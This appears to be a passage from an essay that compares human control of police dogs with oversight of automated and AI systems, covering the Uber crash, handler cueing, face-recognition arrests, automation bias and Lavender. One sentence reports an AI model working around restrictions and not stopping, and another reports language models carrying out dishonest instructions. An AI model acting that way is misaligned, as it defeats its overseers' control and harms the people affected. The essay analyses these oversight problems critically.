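People are also poor at watching for rare problems. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a moving pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. An operator who supervises a reliable weapon has a similar job, because the weapon will rarely make a mistake.

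Even after an alert, people can take a long time to respond. Eriksson and Stanton, in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take back control from an automated car, which took them between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. There was no emergency, so drivers in danger would probably be quicker. But a driver who grabs the wheel in 2 seconds may not yet understand what is on the road.

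A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows how little time a supervisor may have. An Uber test car was driving itself at night, with an operator behind the wheel who could brake or steer at any moment. The US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report on the collision found that the car's sensors detected Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her and didn't brake. When it detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it delayed its response by one second. Uber had designed this delay to prevent needless braking and give the operator a chance to take over. The warning sounded with 0.2 seconds left. The operator had been looking at her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit and killed Herzberg.

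The Board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. That is fair criticism of the operator, but under Uber's design, her braking could help only if she noticed the danger before the car warned her, after a long stretch of driving in which she had nothing to do. The Board also blamed Uber for failing to guard against this kind of inattention.

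An operator also cannot assume that a machine will obey. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that in most of the cases it had found of its model Claude taking unintended actions, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

A fast system is therefore safer with a person in the loop, because a slow operator then causes only a delay. Militaries won't accept this for every weapon, since a ship's defences may have only seconds to hit an incoming missile. In such cases the operator has to control the weapon mostly in advance, by setting where it may fire, at what and for how long.

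Other coercive AI systems leave plenty of time to intervene. A detective with a face-recognition match may have hours or days before making an arrest and can drop the lead at any point, so the system's speed can't explain a wrongful arrest.

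## Whether the pair acts against the right person

A handler who can stop a dog instantly may still let it bite an innocent person if neither realizes the dog has the wrong person. Sometimes a dog seizes a bystander instead of the suspect. A detection dog may signal a scent that isn't there, leading police to search or accuse someone. Sometimes the dog does what it was trained to do, but police were after the wrong person. Better obedience might prevent some bites on bystanders, but it wouldn't prevent false alerts or mistaken suspicions.

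### At least 40 bystanders

The Marshall Project's *She Went Out For A Walk. Then Drogo The Police Dog Charged* counts at least 40 people whom police dogs bit from 2011 to 2020 even though police were not pursuing them. The Marshall Project, AL.com, IndyStar and the Invisible Institute spent a year compiling the count from data and thousands of pages of police records, court files and medical studies.

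The count of 40 bystanders is a minimum, because nobody collects such cases nationally and the reporters could find only bites that had left a record somewhere they looked. The real share of bite victims who are bystanders could be far higher than the roughly one in 800 that this count implies. That ratio divides the partial count by a national estimate, usually put at 3,600 emergency visits a year, over nine years.

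One of the 40 was Ayanna Brooks, who was walking her husky in Washington, DC, late one night in December 2018. Police from nearby Takoma Park, Maryland, were chasing several men who had jumped out of a stolen car. When the handler, Jessica Garrison, pulled up, a colleague's orders distracted her, and her dog Drogo got out of the car without a lead. Garrison shouted at him to get down, but he ran at Brooks and bit her shin. Brooks forced her thumbnail into his mouth. He let go and bit her thumb, and then an officer dragged him away. She needed 21 stitches.

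Drogo had won a "Top Dog" award for tracking, obedience and apprehension, and a month earlier he had found a robbery suspect hiding under a bridge. Garrison thought the lights and sirens had excited Drogo so much that he stopped hearing her. The city called the bite an accident and the first of its kind in the unit's nearly three decades. Kyle Heyen, who also gave evidence in Gordon Mitchum's case, pointed out that many handlers drive with the lead already on the dog so it can't jump out loose.

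Garrison wrote that Brooks and her boyfriend had stepped between the two dogs and kicked at Drogo, which they both deny. Officers also wrote that Neptune had barked and snapped, but the body camera footage shows no evidence of this. Some officers briefly wondered whether Brooks or her boyfriend had stolen the car, so police may not realize their mistake even after a bite.

Drogo had escaped, but dogs also bite bystanders during ordinary searches. A dog on a general search is looking for any person, not a particular one. In Indianapolis in 2015, a dog looking for someone else dragged Mara Mancini, who was pregnant, to the ground on her porch. In 2018, Obi bit Mitchum on his porch in the same city.

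### Following one person's scent

A dog could avoid bystanders if it could pick out one person's scent and ignore everyone else's. Many handlers believe their dogs can do this, but the studies Undark reviews give little support for that belief. In a test of 22 police dogs in Northern Ireland, nearly two-thirds did no better than chance at telling which way a trail led. The two researchers who ran that test later got good results from six dogs, but they had screened those dogs beforehand, and the trail was only 100 metres of carpet squares.

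Leif Woidtke, a German police director, ran a more realistic test. In towns in Saxony, volunteers walked to a T-junction, turned left or right, and stopped 100 metres further on. Five minutes later, a handler gave a dog a scent sample and let it lead. Some samples came from a person who had never been there, so the dog should have found no trail. Woidtke's group reported that the dogs were right up to 82 per cent of the time.

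Two critics, the chemist Kai-Uwe Goss and the animal detection expert Adee Schoon, noticed that handlers had drawn the absent person's sample less than a quarter of the time. The odds of drawing it so rarely by chance were 1 in 88.4 million. Woidtke's group then acknowledged that handlers could improve their chances by avoiding samples marked in red, but denied wrongdoing. The journal published an expression of concern without retracting the paper. Because the handlers had clues to the answer, nobody can credit the 82 per cent to the dogs' sense of smell.

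Dogs can still be useful for tracking. If a driver has just run from a car across an empty field, a dog may find him simply because nobody else has crossed that ground. But in a busy street, police have little reason to treat the dog's choice of person as an identification.

### No drugs, no explosives and 225 alerts

A handler can lead a dog to the expected answer without meaning to, which is known as cueing. The classic example is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to small movements by the people around him. According to Undark, the psychologist Wallace Craig suspected much the same in 1924 of the bloodhounds that white mobs used to hunt Black suspects. He wrote that the mobs accepted whichever Black person the dogs ran down.

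In the best-known experiment on cueing in police dogs, researchers gave handlers a false clue. Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer (2011), in *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes*, tested 18 teams from law enforcement agencies, all certified to find drugs, explosives or both. According to UC Davis (2011), where the researchers worked, they chose a church for the test because it was unlikely ever to have contained drugs or explosives.

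The researchers told the handlers that each of four rooms might hold up to three target scents, and that in two of the rooms red paper marked where the scent was. No room contained drugs or explosives, so every alert was wrong. One room had only the paper, another had hidden sausage and tennis balls to interest the dogs, a third had both in the same place, and the last had neither.

Each team searched each room twice, for five minutes at a time, for a total of 144 searches. An observer wrote down where the handler said the dog had alerted. The handlers called 225 alerts. *False Alerts* (Erowid, 2011) reports that only 21 of the 144 searches, about 15 per cent, had no false alerts.

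The average number of alerts was much the same in all four rooms, so the paper didn't noticeably add to the total, but it did change where the alerts were. In the rooms with paper, handlers reported more alerts at the paper than anywhere else. There were also more alerts at the paper than at the sausage and tennis balls, so the handlers' beliefs influenced the alerts more than the dogs' interest did.

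The study doesn't prove that dogs alert wherever their handlers want, though people sometimes cite it as proof. The researchers recorded what handlers reported and didn't analyse the dogs' behaviour, so they couldn't tell whether a dog had picked up a cue or had only sniffed at something while a handler who expected a find called an alert. Handlers in *Insights from the field* (2026) say themselves that a dog's response can be ambiguous and that they have to judge it. Lit wanted someone to repeat the experiment on video. The study also had no room in which the handlers expected to find nothing, so it can't show how many false alerts they would have called without the misleading briefing. But a driver still has their car searched, whether the dog or the handler made the mistake.

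The closest thing to a replication came nine years later, in *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior* (2020). DeChant, Ford and Hall had 20 professional and 39 amateur teams search three areas, the last of them empty. The researchers told about half the handlers that there were exactly two targets and that one area was empty, and told the others nothing about the number of targets. The two groups had similar rates of false alerts.

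That seems to contradict Lit, but the experiment may hardly have tested the effect of belief, because the groups reported similar expectations of finding something in the empty area. And 40 per cent of the professional teams still called a false alert there. The K9 Nose Work Blog's *Is Your K9 Nose Work Dog Working You* (2014) describes another test, from 2012, in which handlers' beliefs had no statistically significant effect, but this second-hand summary is weak evidence.

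DeChant and colleagues also found that handlers overlooked what their dogs had noticed. When a professional team missed a target, the dog had sniffed around it for about nine and a half seconds longer than around a similar place nearby, so the dog may have detected the target.

Dogs do much better in some tests. In *Comparing narcotics detection canine accuracy across breeds* (2023), Belgian Malinois found about 98 per cent of the drugs, with a false alert rate of about 4 per cent, but they worked in sterile surroundings, which are easier than working conditions. In *Explosive detection canines in the field* (2025), Karpinsky, Browning and colleagues tested 56 working teams against a national standard that requires 90 per cent correct alerts and under 10 per cent false ones. No team met the standard, and the best had 88 per cent correct alerts and 6 per cent false ones.

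Some of the false alerts were to Sharpie pens and anti-static bags, which trainers use to label and store explosives. The dogs had perhaps learned to alert to the smell of these supplies. The evaluators also knew where the explosives were and could have given hints without meaning to, so even these scores may overstate the teams' ability.

### Florida v. Harris and the value of a certificate

American police can search a car without a warrant if they have probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence of a crime. A dog's alert can count as probable cause. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the US Supreme Court decided how much proof of a dog's reliability judges should require.

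In 2006, a sheriff's dog named Aldo alerted at the door handle of Clayton Harris's truck. The deputy found none of the drugs that Aldo had learned to detect, but found ingredients for methamphetamine. When he later stopped Harris again, Aldo alerted again, but the truck held nothing of interest. The deputy kept field records only when he made an arrest. *Cueing and Probable Cause* (Ensminger and Papet, 2011) recounts that Florida's highest court objected that nobody could therefore tell how often Aldo alerted to nothing, and wanted evidence of how a dog performs in the field.

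The US Supreme Court unanimously overturned that decision. If a genuine organisation has certified a dog after testing it in a controlled setting, judges may presume that its alert justifies a search, unless the defendant offers conflicting evidence. The defendant can challenge the test or argue that the handler cued the dog. The Court preferred tests to field records partly because an alert that looks false may be a response to drugs that were there earlier. Aldo's certificate had expired, and he had earned it with a different handler, but the Court was satisfied with his later training.

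A dog may be smelling traces of drugs that are no longer there, which makes it almost impossible to prove that any particular alert was false. According to Erowid, an official review of more than 10,000 alerts in New South Wales found that only 26 per cent of the resulting searches turned up illegal drugs. Live Science's *Can Police Dogs Really Sniff Out Drugs?* describes a Chicago Tribune analysis in which the figure was 44 per cent for roadside alerts, but only 27 per cent when the driver was Hispanic.

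The lower figure for Hispanic drivers is what one would expect if officers' suspicions were influencing the alerts. But it could also arise with a perfectly unbiased dog, if police had it sniff more Hispanic drivers who had no drugs. Suppose a dog alerts to 90 per cent of cars that contain drugs and 10 per cent of cars that don't. The share of its alerts that are right depends heavily on which cars it sniffs:

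| | Certification test | Roadside |
|---|---|---|
| Cars with drugs, per 100 | 50 | 5 |
| Correct alerts | 45 | 4.5 |
| False alerts | 5 | 9.5 |
| **Share of alerts that are right** | **90%** | **32%** |

These numbers are invented, but the effect is general. A dog can earn its certificate fairly and still be wrong in most of its alerts on the road. A court that sees only the certificate will overestimate how likely an alert is to be right. Field records, despite their faults, are the obvious way to find out how often the dog's alerts are correct.

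The Supreme Court also objected that field records leave out the drugs a dog misses, since officers never learn of them. The objection is fair, and dogs may miss a lot. Connections' *Drug detection dogs* reports Australian research on festivalgoers who had encountered a dog while carrying drugs. In 98 per cent of those encounters, the dog failed to detect the drugs.

### Scent line-ups

A false alert can get someone's car searched, and it can also be used as evidence against them at trial. In a scent line-up, a dog smells something connected with a crime and then chooses among samples from several people. Erowid describes a line-up that Texas police held three years after a murder, in which three dogs smelled the victim's clothing and then coffee cans containing swabs from six people. The investigator testified that the dogs had alerted to the defendant's can, and a jury convicted the defendant.

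In 2010, the state's highest criminal court acquitted the man, Richard Winfrey, and ruled that a scent line-up can't support a conviction if it is the only or main evidence. It didn't ban the technique. Winfrey's daughter Megan was still in prison for the same murder, and the court didn't acquit her until 2013.

In Florida, William Dillon spent 27 years in prison for a 1981 murder. A handler had testified that his dog linked Dillon to a bloodstained shirt. DNA tests later ruled Dillon out as the wearer, and he went free in 2008. The jury also heard from a jailhouse informant, so the dog evidence wasn't solely to blame, but it must have seemed to confirm what the other witnesses said. TIME's *Dogs and the Scent of a Crime* reports that Charles Mesloh, the criminologist and former handler, feared that misuse would discredit scent evidence altogether, as had happened to the polygraph.

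If the handler knows which sample is the suspect's, a line-up may produce little more than the handler's own opinion. Tests can be designed to prevent this. In the explosives-dog tests for *Investigation of the Impact of Extraneous Odours on the Detection Capability* (2026), neither the handler nor the operator knew which box held the target. The handler turned away while the dog searched, and a coloured light then showed whether the dog had earned a reward. Techdirt's *Drug Dog Testing Process Eliminates Handler Bias. Unsurprisingly, Cops Don't Like It* (2017) describes one American association's attempt to remove handler bias from certification.

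### When a second check helps

Ensminger and Papet point out that if a handler has passed a hunch to the dog, the dog's alert gives the hunch no independent support, even though the two look like separate pieces of evidence.

The difference can be large. Suppose police act against someone only if two checkers both approve, and each checker wrongly approves 10 per cent of innocent people. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong about the same person 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent of the time. If the second simply follows the first, both will be wrong 10 per cent of the time, and the second check is worthless. For anything in between, let *r* be the correlation between their errors:

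*chance that both are wrong = 0.01 + 0.09r*

With a correlation of 0.5, the chance is 5.5 per cent, so half the benefit of the second check has gone.

A correct answer also doesn't prove that the dog reached it independently of its handler. In *Feasibility study on using a detection dog to localize hibernacula* (2026), researchers tested whether a dog could find hibernating adders at places they had already confirmed by radio tracking. The dog indicated the right place at two sites, but the researchers accepted only one as an independent find because the handler had unintentionally steered the dog at the other. When a dog alerts on somebody's car, a court should be at least as careful to check whether the handler steered it.

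### Measuring what the human adds

Engineers have tried to put a number on the same problem for people who work with machines. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, use entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. Let *Y* be the machine's classification of an object as a target or not, and *Z* what finally happens to it, an attack or no attack. The human share of responsibility is then

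*Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)*

Here *H(Z)* is the uncertainty about the outcome before we know the machine's classification, and *H(Z|Y)* is the uncertainty that remains once we know it. The share is 0 if the classification fully predicts the outcome, which means the human has added nothing, and 1 if the classification doesn't help predict the outcome at all.

For example, suppose a machine labels half of all objects as targets, and its operator overrides both labels equally often:

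| How often the operator overrides the machine | Human share |
|---|---|
| Never | 0 |
| 1 time in 100 | 0.08 |
| 1 time in 10 | 0.47 |
| Half the time | 1 |

An operator who ignores the machine and tosses a coin would get the highest possible score. The model therefore measures how much a person affects the outcome, not whether the effect is good. A low score can even reflect good judgment, since a rational operator will usually follow a machine that is better at the task.

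Douer and Meyer apply the model to a weapon whose operator makes the final decision on every attack, and find that the human share is often low. They conclude that a policy of keeping a human in the loop can be misleading. Their example assumes that the operator is rational, knows how accurate the machine is and has information unrelated to the machine's. It also leaves out time pressure. A hurried operator who sees only the machine's camera image may contribute less than the model predicts.

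The same formula would work for a dog. If the handler's hunch always predicts the alert, the dog's share is 0, no matter how good its sense of smell is.

### Starting with the wrong person

In 2017, Pittsburgh police responded to a mistaken report of a burglary, and their dog bit Robert Aldred, the tenant, who had been asleep in bed. The dog had found the person in the building, as it was supposed to. Because the error was in the report, a better or less suggestible dog would also have found Aldred.

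Face recognition can lead police to suspect the wrong person before any officer leaves the station. The software compares a picture from a crime with a database of faces and returns the closest matches. In January 2020, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop, after the software matched an image from the shop's cameras to his old driving licence photograph. A detective had put the photograph in a line-up and shown it to a security contractor, who picked Williams but had seen the theft only on the shop's footage. Police held Williams for about 30 hours.

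The line-up was not an independent check on the software, because face recognition picks out people who resemble the offender, and a witness who then sees their photographs is unusually likely to make the same mistake. This happened again in Detroit in 2023, when police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after a face recognition match and an identification by the victim. She was eight months pregnant, and the victim had not described the carjacker as pregnant.

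In a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit's police agreed not to arrest anyone on a face-recognition match alone, or on a photo line-up that follows directly from a match. They now also need independent evidence. The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that American police had wrongfully arrested at least eight people after face-recognition matches. This figure is a minimum, like the one for bystander bites. The Post reported that police had often skipped basic checks in these cases, such as looking into an alibi.

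### Experiments on automation bias

Even people with independent information may abandon it when a machine's answer contradicts it. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments on a simulated drone mission. Participants briefly saw pictures of enemies and allies, decided whether a target was an enemy or an ally, and then heard a robot's randomly chosen answer before making a final choice. When the robot's answer differed from theirs, they changed their minds about 58 per cent of the time in one experiment and 67 per cent in the other. The participants weren't soldiers, and nobody's life was at stake.

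Experience helps people catch an AI system's mistakes, but not enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. They deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
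| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted bad advice more than twice as often as the beginners, which gives some support to people who would rely on a trained handler. But the experienced radiologists still got most of those cases wrong. Nathan Wood could reply that they knew mammograms well but hardly knew the AI system, while his handlers would have watched their system fail in training. The experiment doesn't test whether that training would help.

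### A bag of crisps in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He had just eaten a bag of crisps and put the empty bag in his pocket. Omnilert, an AI system that searches images from the school district's cameras for guns, flagged him. Police arrived, pointed guns at him, handcuffed him, searched him and found the bag.

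People had checked the alert twice by then. Omnilert's own reviewers looked at the image and agreed that it resembled a gun, The Baltimore Banner reported, so that check repeated the software's mistake. The school district's safety staff got it right. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert sends the alert |
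| 7:05–7:06 pm | Safety staff review it and cancel it |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports it to the school's police officer, who calls the local station |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives |

The principal hadn't noticed the cancellation. According to the state's inspector general for education, whose findings The Baltimore Banner also reported, someone who zoomed in on the image on a phone could easily overlook the message. The district said it had trained its principals in person, but it had no attendance records to prove it. Cancelling an alert meant that the safety staff took no further action, but it didn't prevent anyone else from acting.

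The inspector general found no bias in the software, which detects objects without regard to race. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, was not convinced and asked whether the principal would have called the police if Allen, who is Black, and his teammates had been white. The finding about the software doesn't settle that question, because a person decided to report the alert.

Fifteen people received the alert, and the extra recipients made a mistake more likely. Requiring two checkers to both approve an action makes false alarms rarer, but letting either one call the police makes them more common. If each is independently wrong 10 per cent of the time, at least one will be wrong 19 per cent of the time. Charles County, also in Maryland, uses the same software but sends its alerts only to its security team, which decides whether to involve the police.

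## Whether handlers choose force with restraint

A bite may be unjustified even when the dog obeys and police have the right person, as with Jeffery Ryans in Salt Lake City. The fault then lies in the handler's decision to order it.

### Jeffery Ryans and the officer who gave the command

Salt Lake City police went to Jeffery Ryans's house on 24 April 2020 after his daughter told a 911 operator that he had hit her mother. When Officer Nickolas Pearce arrived with his dog, Tuco, Ryans was standing in the fenced backyard. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Salt Lake City officer charged with a felony* (2020) describes body camera footage in which Ryans puts his hands up and tells the officers where to find the gate. Ryans said one officer shouted at him to come over while another shouted at him to get on the ground.

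According to prosecutors, Pearce kicked Ryans in the leg three seconds after entering the yard, and Ryans dropped to his knees with his hands still raised. Pearce gave the command "hit", and Tuco bit Ryans's left leg. While another officer sat on Ryans and handcuffed him, Pearce repeated the command. He told the dog "good boy" as Ryans screamed.

Pearce told the city's Civilian Review Board that Ryans had one hand on the fence and seemed to be getting up to fight. The board saw no discernible attempt to stand up or climb in the footage. Pearce explained the praise as reinforcement, which he said police dogs need because they don't naturally want to bite people. At his trial for aggravated assault, he put more weight on the risk of escape, and testified that he thought Ryans was about to flee over the back wall. He also said he gave one of his later commands to make Tuco keep his grip in one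 place, because the dog might otherwise have bitten up and down the leg (FOX 13's *Jury acquits Salt Lake City K-9 handler charged with assault*).

Other officers disagreed about what Ryans was doing. FOX 13's *1 of 2 assault charges against Salt Lake City K9 handler dismissed* reports that two of Pearce's colleagues, called by the prosecution, testified that Ryans had not followed orders. Wendell Nope, who runs police dog training in Utah, saw no active resistance and said that Pearce and Tuco would have failed a similar training exercise. Nope also testified that Utah trains officers to stop and consider why someone isn't responding before they send a dog.

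In February 2024 the jury acquitted Pearce after about 90 minutes, according to KSL's *Jury finds Salt Lake officer not guilty of assault*. The verdict means that prosecutors did not prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, but it does not settle whether Pearce needed to order the bite. The jurors never heard from the police chief, who had suspended the use of dogs for arrests after seeing the footage.

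The city's reviewers disagreed about what restraint required of Pearce. FOX 13's *Acquitted at trial, Salt Lake City K-9 handler found to have used* reports that the police department cleared him over Ryans but found that he had used excessive force on a burglary suspect in 2019, by ordering a second bite after the man had rolled over and held up his hands. The civilian board had reached the opposite conclusion in both cases. "Good judgement" is a vague standard for a handler with a few seconds to decide if reviewers with months to think can't agree on whether he met it.

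Pearce had been an officer for 14 years, with no sustained disciplinary findings at the department, and his union described him as highly trained. A department that chose handlers by record and training would probably have chosen him, so if the bite was wrong, it is hard to blame careless selection.

### Raised hands

The Salt Lake Tribune and the television station FOX 13 then examined 39 body camera videos of bites by dogs from the three largest police departments in Salt Lake County. FOX 13's *Some Utah police dogs bite even when suspects are surrendering* reports that in eight videos, about a fifth, the person had their hands up or was lying face down when the dog attacked. In seven, the dog kept biting after officers had handcuffed the person.

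If handlers can be relied on to use restraint, bites on people who have surrendered should be rare, but they make up a fifth of the bites in the videos. Some of those dogs may have bitten without an order, though, and in some of the seven long bites the dog may have ignored a command to let go. The videos also leave out every arrest that ended without a bite, so they can't show how often people who surrender to a dog team are harmed.

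Joe McBride, the police union president and a former handler, disputed that these people had surrendered. He said someone with raised hands may still be able to flee or reach a weapon, and so is "not necessarily compliant". That is true of some suspects, but almost anyone who isn't yet in handcuffs could flee, so applying his argument as a general rule would excuse nearly every bite.

One of the videos shows a 14-year-old boy who had broken into a closed Burger King in June 2020. He was standing on the counter with his hands in the air when the handler, D. Clawson, ordered his dog to bite. Clawson pulled him down and pushed his face into the floor while the dog bit his leg. The family's lawyer said the boy had more than 37 puncture wounds.

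Clawson said he ordered the bite because another officer, Miles Southworth, had told him the boy was holding scissors. Southworth had also told him, before the bite, that the boy had dropped them. Southworth called the dog a "really good option", partly because city policy forbids using a Taser on someone who could fall from a height and be seriously hurt. A rule meant to prevent injuries had therefore helped lead the officers to use the dog. The civilian board found the force excessive, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Salt Lake City officer used ‘excessive force’ when ordering dog to bite* (2021).

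Handlers can also ignore a colleague who sees the situation more clearly. In July 2023 Jaddarius Rose, a truck driver, stood with his hands up beside an Ohio highway after a long chase. A state trooper shouted repeatedly not to release the dog while Rose's hands were up, but Ryan Speakman, a handler from the town of Circleville, ordered it to bite Rose anyway. The town fired Speakman and later paid settlements to both men, as WYSU's *Circleville settles with victim and fired officer* (2024) reports.

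### 243 bites in Indianapolis

Reporters from The Marshall Project, IndyStar and other outlets looked at how the whole Indianapolis police department used its dogs. The department recorded 243 bites from 2017 to 2019, or about one every five days. Its bite rate per resident was the highest among the police departments of the 20 largest American cities, and five times the rate in Los Angeles.

Nearly 60 per cent of the people bitten faced only low-level, non-violent charges, meaning traffic infractions, misdemeanours or the lowest grade of felony. At least 65 per cent had no weapon and did not act violently. One man had ridden a moped without a headlight and fled at 30 miles an hour, and another had taken a $5 tip from a restaurant table.

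The 65 per cent figure is cautious because reporters did not count a case towards it if any document hinted at danger, even a dispatcher's note that the person might be armed. This largely answers the complaint that critics judge officers by facts that emerged later. The figure for offences is weaker because it relies mainly on the charges that followed the arrest, and officers may have suspected a more serious offence at the time. In about one case in six, usually involving a minor, the reporters found no court record and relied on the police's own reports.

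The department's deputy chief, Josh Barker, replied that his officers had followed the law and department policy. He said the department treats anyone who flees in a vehicle as dangerous, and cited a 2011 Supreme Court decision that counted such flight as a violent felony. That case, *Sykes v. United States*, was about prison terms for repeat offenders, and the Court overruled it in 2015.

The department also pointed out that only 12 to 16 per cent of its dogs' apprehensions in those years included a bite, below the 20 per cent it cited as a federal guideline. At an average of 14 per cent, 243 bites would mean roughly 1,700 apprehensions with a dog in three years. Most people the dogs helped catch were not bitten, which is evidence of restraint once a dog is on the scene. But the handlers took dogs to so many minor incidents that even a modest bite rate produced hundreds of injuries.

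Barker was probably right that most of the bites were within policy, but nearly 60 per cent of them would apparently have broken the stricter rules in Seattle or Washington, DC. Craig Patton, the unit's head trainer, said he didn't know of anybody ever suggesting that police could use "a less lethal tool" too much. But a gun was never the alternative to using a dog on the man who took the tip.

The people bitten are often young. In Indianapolis, 15 per cent were under 18. Wasilczuk writes that police dogs in Baton Rouge bit a teenager about once every three weeks from 2017 to 2019. Bryn Stole and Grace Toohey, in *The City Where Police Unleash Dogs on Black Teens* (2021), counted 53 people aged 17 or under among at least 146 bitten there, or more than a third. Seattle urges officers not to use dogs on minors except in a few circumstances, such as after a violent crime, according to The Marshall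 Project's *5 Takeaways From Our Investigation of Indianapolis Police Dogs*.

### Race and the choice of denominator

Black people made up 55 per cent of those bitten by police dogs in Indianapolis but 28 per cent of the city's population. In Sacramento, California, 43 per cent of the times police used dogs as force were against Black people, who are 14 per cent of residents. The US Department of Justice reported in 2015 that in Ferguson, Missouri, which was about two-thirds Black, every person bitten whose race the police had recorded was Black. In Los Angeles County, a monitor of the sheriff's department found in 2013 that everyone the department's dogs had bitten in the first half of that year was Black or Latino.

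However, in *To Bite or Not to Bite*, Hickey and Hoffman (2003) found that white suspects were more likely to be bitten in dog apprehensions by the police of Montgomery County, Maryland. The trainer's confidential database that Wasilczuk mentions, which covers about 4,500 dogs at 1,500 agencies, also shows white people bitten proportionally more often, although the agencies don't always record race.

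Both sets of findings can be true at once, because they divide the bites by different things. The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Arrests | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| Apprehensions with a dog | 300 | 200 |
| Bites | 45 | 40 |
| **Bites per 100,000 residents** | **45** | **13** |
| **Bites per 1,000 arrests** | **15** | **10** |
| **Bites per 100 apprehensions with a dog** | **15** | **20** |

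Black residents of this city are more than three times as likely as white residents to be bitten by a police dog. Among people who are arrested, Black people are one and a half times as likely as white people to be bitten. Among suspects whom a dog helped to catch, white people are more likely to be bitten.

The number of bites per resident depends both on handlers' choices and on what happened before they arrived, including where police patrol and whom they stop. Christy Lopez wants to end the use of dogs that bite, but she told The Marshall Project that most handlers try to be objective. She thought the gap in Indianapolis probably reflected a justice system that deals disproportionately with Black and Hispanic people.

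Dividing bites by apprehensions has the opposite fault, because it ignores the handler's decision to bring the dog. In the example, police used a dog in 10 per cent of arrests of Black people and 5 per cent of arrests of white people. If the extra Black suspects were wanted for minor offences and gave up at once, sending dogs after them would lower the bite ratio for Black people. Biased deployment could then make the handlers look fair, or even biased against white suspects.

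A better test would compare, by race, how often handlers sent a dog and how often it bit in incidents with a similar offence, threat and attempt to escape. The city figures show that police dogs injure Black residents at a much higher rate, but without that comparison it's unclear how much of the difference comes from handlers' choices.

### A handler who numbered his bites

Morteza Amiri, a dog handler in Antioch, California, stopped a cyclist in July 2019, by his own account for riding without a light. He punched the man, took him to the ground and called for his dog, Purcy, to bite. Amiri then sent colleagues pictures of the wounds and joked that something on the dog's face was a piece of the man's flesh. In his report, he gave being alone as one of his reasons for using the dog, although another officer was riding along and helped to deploy it.

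In March 2025 a federal jury convicted Amiri of violating the cyclist's civil rights and falsifying the report. That June a judge sentenced him to seven years in prison for these crimes and for fraudulently getting a pay rise with a degree someone else had earned for him, according to *Former Antioch Police Officer Sentenced To Seven Years In Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). The jury acquitted him of conspiracy and of two other charges over dog bites, according to *7-Year Sentence for Former Antioch Police Officer Stands Out* (KQED).

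Two fellow officers were convicted of the conspiracy charge, Eric Rombough through a guilty plea and Devon Wenger by another jury. According to the prosecutors' final summary, *Last Of Former Antioch And Pittsburg Police Officers Sentenced* (2026), officers used force, including dog bites, as "punishment" and kept photographs as trophies.

The indictment, *United States of America v. Morteza Amiri* (2023), alleges that Purcy bit at least 28 people in under three years and that Amiri numbered the bites in messages to friends. Given the acquittals, many of those bites may have been lawful. The indictment also notes that Amiri had reported hundreds of hours of training with dogs, including on when the law allows a bite. He had the knowledge and the familiarity with his dog that Nathan Wood asks of a handler, but he used them to hurt someone. Nobody knows how common such cases are, because few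 handlers put their motives in writing.

### What obedience can't fix

A perfectly obedient dog might have spared Gordon Mitchum's foot, but it would still have bitten Ryans and the cyclist in Antioch. Better obedience prevents harm that the person in charge doesn't intend, but it doesn't prevent deliberate misuse or bad judgement.

A dog's obedience may make misuse easier. A dog that kept some of its natural reluctance to bite people would be less useful against an armed man, but it might also hesitate to bite a man on his knees. Human subordinates sometimes refuse cruel orders.

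Acting through an agent may also make cruelty feel less like the handler's own act. Donald Cook, a lawyer who collects videos of police dog bites, told MPR News that an officer has to swing a baton himself, "but with the dog, it's the dog that did it", a description that handlers reject.

Experiments with AI give Cook's suspicion some support. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis and colleagues paid people according to the dice rolls they reported. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but most cheated when they could hand the job to a machine and set it a goal, such as maximising profit. In a related test, language models carried out fully dishonest instructions far more often than human agents did. Added safeguards reduced this compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. Cheating for small sums is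 very different from ordering an attack, but in both cases a person can get a result without doing the act themselves.

### Lavender

The best-known reports of people approving targets proposed by a machine concern Israel's war in Gaza. Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call. They described a system called Lavender that rated how likely each person was to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Early in the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people.

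According to these officers, the army approved Lavender's lists for general use after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding about 90 per cent correct. An officer might then spend 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. One said that he had "zero added value as a human". The army often bombed the men at home, with their families, and allowed the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a junior militant.

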